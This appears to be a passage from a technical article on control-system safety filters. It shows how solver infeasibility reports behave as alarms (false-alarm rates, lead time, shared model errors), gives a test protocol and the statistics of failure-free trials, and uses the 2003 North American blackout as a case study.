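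### Why most reports can be false alarms

Suppose that no safe action exists in 1% of the situations a controller meets. The solver reports "infeasible" in 99% of those situations and in 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 situations:

| | No safe action exists | A safe action exists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver reports "infeasible" | 990 | 4,950 | 5,940 |
| Solver returns a solution | 10 | 94,050 | 94,060 |

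Only 990 of the 5,940 infeasibility reports, about 17%, come from dangerous situations. Among the 94,060 "solved" answers, 10 do, or about 1 in 10,000. The solver flags nearly every dangerous situation, but safe situations are 99 times as common, so flagging 5% of them produces five false alarms for every correct one.

If danger has probability $p$, the solver flags a share $s$ of dangerous situations and a share $f$ of safe ones, then

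$$\text{share of reports that are real} = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}.$$

If danger occurred in only 0.1% of situations, the share would drop to about 2% with the same controller. With danger at its original frequency, cutting the 5% to 0.5% would raise the share from 17% to 67%.

An alarm that is right 17% of the time can justify an automatic fallback. With five false alarms for every real one, the fallback is worthwhile if the harm it prevents in a real case is more than five times the harm done by one unnecessary intervention. The same alarm is poorly suited to a person who has to investigate every report and may start to ignore them.

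### Lead time

Lead time is the time between the infeasibility report and the last moment at which a safe action exists. Suppose a car is coasting towards an obstacle at 20 m/s, and its solver assumes that the brakes deliver at least 6 m/s². The solver first reports "infeasible" at 33.3 m. If the brakes actually deliver 7.5 m/s², the car can still stop until it is 26.7 m away, so the lead time is 0.33 seconds. On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s², the last safe moment was at 40 m, before the report, so the lead time is −0.33 seconds. For the earlier controller that planned one second ahead, the lead time was −1.67 seconds.

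With the better brakes, the report at 33.3 m counts as a false alarm because the car can still stop. But a fallback can prevent a crash only if the report comes while a safe action still exists. After that, it can at best reduce the harm. Engineers should therefore keep a separate count of false alarms where danger would have followed within, say, a second if the controller had carried on. If 1,000 of the 4,950 false alarms above were early warnings like this, a third of all reports would be signs of present or imminent danger.

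The controller can't use all of the lead time. If it needs 0.1 seconds to detect the failure and switch, and the brakes need another 0.2 seconds to respond, only 0.03 of the 0.33 seconds is left. A more cautious model gives more lead time but also more false alarms. If the solver assumed 5 m/s², it would report infeasibility at 40 m, which would double the lead time for the car with good brakes.

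Lead time also depends on when a constraint enters the problem. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) notes that a filter can become infeasible because it activates an obstacle's constraint too late. Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams*, calculate the activation distance needed for robots in a simulated warehouse. Their slowest-braking drone can decelerate at 1 m/s², but a person may accelerate towards it at 0.5 m/s², which leaves 0.5 m/s² to reduce the closing speed. At a closing speed of 2.3 m/s, the drone needs 5.29 m to stop the approach. Adding the 1 m it must keep from people and a 5 cm margin gives 6.34 m. The filter activates the constraint at 7 m, so it has 0.66 m, or about 0.29 seconds, to spare.

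Some constraints appear without warning. In the same warehouse, a robot must keep a hazardous load 2 m from people as soon as it picks the load up. When the researchers removed a check that delays unsafe pickups, 217 pickups in 100 episodes of one scenario began with a person already closer than allowed.

### When the model is wrong everywhere at once

The 1-in-10,000 figure assumes that the model is as good as the engineers think. Suppose instead that every car in a fleet has weaker brakes than its model allows for. The solvers receive the same inputs, so they flag the same 5,940 situations, but more situations are now dangerous. The numbers below are again hypothetical.

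| Real brakes | Situations with no safe action | Reports that are real | "Solved" answers that hide danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled | 1,000 | 990 of 5,940 (17%) | 10 of 94,060 (1 in 9,406) |
| Weaker in every car | 4,000 | 3,000 of 5,940 (51%) | 1,000 of 94,060 (1 in 94) |
| Stronger in every car | 200 | 200 of 5,940 (3%) | 0 of 94,060 |

With weak brakes, half of the alarms are real, a larger share than before, but danger is also 100 times as likely when the answer is "solved". An engineer who tracked only false alarms would wrongly conclude that the alarm had improved.

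Long-run averages also hide this problem. If rain, for example, weakens the brakes on one day in a hundred, the average rate of hidden danger only doubles, to about 2 in 10,000, yet half of the missed dangers occur on those few days. A second solver doesn't help if it uses the same model.

In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a shared error on a simulated car near the limit of its tyres' grip. Their filter uses a neural network to estimate whether the car can stay on the track, given an assumed friction coefficient. The true coefficient was 0.92, and each setting had 30 trials. Without the filter, the car left the track in every trial.

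| Error in assumed grip | Trials in which the car left the track |
|---|---|
| Up to about 0.10 | None |
| 0.20 too low | 40% |
| 0.20 too high | 43% |
| 0.30 in either direction | About 90% |

The filter changed the driving commands on 92% of steps at the lowest assumed grip but only 60% at the highest, so it intervened least when it overestimated grip the most. On a more slippery surface, with a true coefficient of 0.72, overestimating grip by 0.20 caused failures in 73% of trials, against 17% for underestimating it by the same amount. Underestimating grip still caused failures because commands suited to a slippery road can send a car with more grip off the track. Sahin and colleagues counted interventions, not infeasible problems, but an optimistic model can prevent an infeasibility alarm in the same way.

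They also tested the filter on a real car, with a professional driver who tried to leave the track. The car stayed within its limits in every session, at assumed grips from 0.80 to 1.00. It also stayed within them in separate sessions under an autonomous racing controller. In those sessions, its measured acceleration limits differed from the model's by up to 3.22 m/s² in some directions, an error they could not have detected from violations alone. They did not test the car at assumed grips of 0.72 and 1.12, where the first failures in simulation had occurred.

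### Infeasibility and violations in a warehouse

Wu and colleagues published both infeasibility rates and safety violations. In most of their scenarios, eight robots shared a 12-by-12-metre area with four people who ignored them. Each robot solved its own barrier program every 0.05 seconds. Each scenario ran for 100 episodes of 40 seconds. Of the infeasible programs, 98% were conflicts, in which each constraint could be satisfied by itself but not all of them together. A violation occurred when a robot or its load came closer to something than a rule allowed.

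| Scenario | Programs infeasible | Episodes with a violation | Violations that began within 1 s after a conflict | Robot-steps within 1 s after a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original team | 1.2% | 22% | 45 of 45 | 2.0% |
| New robot types | 1.1% | 20% | 31 of 31 | 1.9% |
| New robot and load combinations | 1.6% | 40% | 108 of 108 | 2.6% |
| 32 robots | 2.2% | 70% | 282 of 282 | 3.3% |

All 466 violations followed a conflict, although the seconds after conflicts made up only 2% to 3% of robot-steps. This is strong evidence that infeasibility predicted violations here. The researchers' theory also predicts this. They prove that, in continuous time, if the robots' braking ability is not overstated and every robot follows its program whenever the program has a solution, safety can fail only after a conflict. The proof therefore doesn't apply to a filter with a wrong model.

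The table doesn't show how many conflicts were false alarms, but the published rates allow a rough estimate. In the original team's 640,000 robot-steps, about 7,500 programs were in conflict and 12,800 steps fell within a second after a conflict. Each separate conflict adds at most 20 steps to the second figure, so there were roughly 260 separate conflicts, compared with 45 violations. About one in six came before a violation. The others weren't necessarily false alarms, because the robots' fallback, which minimises a penalty on broken constraints, may have prevented some violations.

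The violations were also mostly mild. The median deepest intrusion was 10% to 17% of the required distance, and in 56% to 68% of cases the robot wasn't moving towards the other party when the violation began. A person walking into a robot's space can cause a violation that the robot can do little to prevent.

To test a wrong model, Wu and colleagues designed a drone's barrier function assuming twice the drone's real braking ability, then sent a person straight at the drone from 91 starting states. With a decay constant of 1, the program became infeasible in 1% of encounters. With a constant of 30, it became infeasible in all of them, and the drone came too close in 48%. Infeasibility still worked as a warning because the program included the drone's true acceleration limits. If engineers had overstated those too, the solver could have returned commands the drone could not carry out.

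Infeasibility gives no warning about a constraint that is missing from the filter. The researchers also tested a filter whose hand-written rule table didn't list a new type of hazardous load. With this filter, the robots violated the required distance in 99% of episodes because the filter never received that constraint.

A lower infeasibility rate doesn't always mean a proportionate gain in safety. A learned controller trained together with the filter cut the rate by 18% to 41%, but clearly reduced the time spent in violation in only one scenario. Comparing rates between different filters is even less reliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) adds a constraint that keeps every plan in the region where several neural networks make similar predictions of the plant's behavior. The filter can then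 return "no solution" in a safe state that the training data didn't cover. Removing the constraint would make the problem easier to solve, but Frauenknecht and colleagues attribute the frequent failures of earlier filters to ignoring this uncertainty.

### A test protocol

Engineers can measure these rates for their own controller in simulation, where they know the true plant and can let a dangerous situation run its course.

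1. **Log every solve.** The logs described earlier already hold the state, status, slack and solve time, and engineers should add the action. Software should also raise an alarm when no new status arrives. If a controller rejects plans for several reasons, the log should keep them apart. In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026), a strict cost test let the controller use only 4.4% of a learned robot-arm controller's proposals, although the learned controllers in the study broke a constraint in at most 7% of episodes without the filter. Most of those rejections had nothing to do with danger.
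2. **Replay the flagged states.** As in the earlier check for false solver reports, a slower solver tries each one again, but now with a longer horizon and fewer cautious assumptions. The engineers then run any plan it finds on the simulated plant. If it stays within the limits and ends in a safe set, the report was a false alarm.
3. **Replay a random sample of solved states.** Flagged states reveal only false alarms, because missed dangers are among the solved ones.
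4. **Find the lead time.** The engineers replay states before and after each report, with the controller carrying on as it was, to find the last state from which the slow solver still has a safe plan.
5. **Inject model errors beyond the bound.** Each error should apply to a whole batch of runs, such as brakes 5%, 10% and 20% weaker than the weakest in the uncertainty set. The engineers record the error at which violations first follow "solved" answers.
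6. **Count violations after "solved".** They should check against the full list of safety requirements, including any that the controller's problem omits.

Wu and colleagues made a comparison like the second step at 78,837 states. Every robot's own program had a solution at 92.4% of them, and the researchers found a joint action for the whole team at 94.4%. So in about a quarter of the states where at least one robot had no solution, the team did have one, and the infeasibility came from how the filter divided responsibility between robots.

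Failure to find a plan is weaker evidence, since the slower solver may also have missed one. For the simple body in their tests, Zhang and colleagues could tell exactly which starts were unsafe because full braking is its best response. A start is unsafe if the stopping distance, $v^2/2$, exceeds the distance to the limit. Unsafe starts make up one twelfth of the range they sampled, or about 341 of 4,096 starts, close to the 350 they found. Nobody knows the true set of safe states for their humanoid robot, so they analysed the starts from which every controller failed, without calling those starts physically infeasible.

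Engineers should test the solver separately, on problems whose answers they know. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) describes a demanding test for false solver reports, a benchmark of 2,560 random programs of which 640 are infeasible by a relative margin of only 0.00000001. One of the paper's proposed algorithms identified all 640.

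### What a run without failures supports

If each trial fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. It falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so zero failures in $n$ trials supports a failure rate of at most about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. The 30 failure-free trials at each grip setting in the racing study therefore rule out only failure rates above about 10%. To support a missed-danger rate of at most 1 in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 independent "solved" situations, none of them dangerous.

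Successive control steps are not independent, because one bad estimate can spoil a whole run. Sinha and colleagues therefore calibrate their camera monitor so that its guarantee covers a complete trajectory rather than each step separately. The race-car filter described earlier had a feasible program at all 74,590 steps in 120 episodes. Counting steps suggests an infeasibility rate below 1 in 25,000 per step, but counting episodes supports only an upper limit of 2.5% per episode. The 466 warehouse violations likewise came from only 152 episodes.

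Even separate test episodes are not independent if they share a model error. A thousand test runs on dry roads can be good evidence of a low failure rate on dry roads, but they provide almost no evidence about wet roads. Engineers need separate trials for each condition that could change the plant's behavior across its whole operating range.

### The August 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a power failure spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. A grid operator's software had stopped giving usable solutions while the danger grew, which makes the case relevant even though no learned controller was involved. The official report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, describes the sequence of events.

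The operator was MISO, which coordinated grid reliability across much of the Midwest. Its state estimator fitted a model of the network to measurements, normally every five minutes. A second program used the result to test whether the grid could survive the loss of another line or power plant. MISO considered both tools still under development.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | The estimator's solution disagrees too much with the measurements, because the model includes a line that is out of service |
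| 13:00 | An analyst fixes the problem but forgets to switch automatic operation back on |
| 14:02 | Another line, Stuart–Atlanta, fails, and the model isn't updated |
| Shortly after 14:14 | The alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, fails without notice |
| About 14:40 | MISO staff restart the automatic runs, but the estimator finds no solution |
| 15:05 | FirstEnergy loses a major line, and its grid can no longer safely withstand certain further losses |
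| 15:09 | An engineer suspects Stuart–Atlanta, but a MISO operator wrongly says that it is in service |
| 15:41 | With the line's status corrected, the second program produces a result |
| 15:46 | Only cutting at least 1,500 MW of demand might still prevent the blackout, and it may already be too late |
| 16:06 | The loss of another line starts the uncontrolled cascade |

The failure to solve at 14:40 was a false alarm about the grid. Investigators later simulated more than 800 possible failures from the conditions just before 15:05, and the grid could withstand each one. The Stuart–Atlanta line had no significant effect on FirstEnergy's system. But the missing solution correctly showed that the model no longer matched the network, and until someone corrected the model, MISO could not see the danger that began at 15:05. The first usable result came at 15:41, so the lead time before 15:46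 was at most about five minutes. If staff had corrected the line's status at 14:40, they would have had about 40 minutes, from the first insecure state at 15:05 until 15:46.

FirstEnergy's alarm software failed, and the system had no alarm for that failure. The operators received no new alarms and took the silence as normal. According to *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the body responsible for grid reliability standards, more than 90 minutes passed before they began to suspect that the software had failed.

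An unsolved calculation can also point to a real physical limit. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force simulated the loss of a nuclear plant near Cleveland and then raised local demand. After an increase of about 150 MW, the model had no solution for the voltage at an important substation. The investigators took this as a sign that no stability margin remained and that the voltage might collapse. They could infer this because they had first matched the model to more than 1,500 measurements. MISO's model was known to be unreliable that afternoon, so its failure to solve indicated only that the state of the grid was unknown.

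### Manipulated inputs

The wrong line status at MISO was an accident, but an attacker can also falsify a controller's inputs. *Adversarial Examples for Model-Based Control* (Li, Topcu and Chinchali, 2022) reports that forged forecasts raised the control cost of a battery-storage system by 8,500% in tests with real electricity-demand data, and that such forgeries can make a controller's optimisation problem infeasible. False measurements can also suppress an alarm when the plant is in danger.
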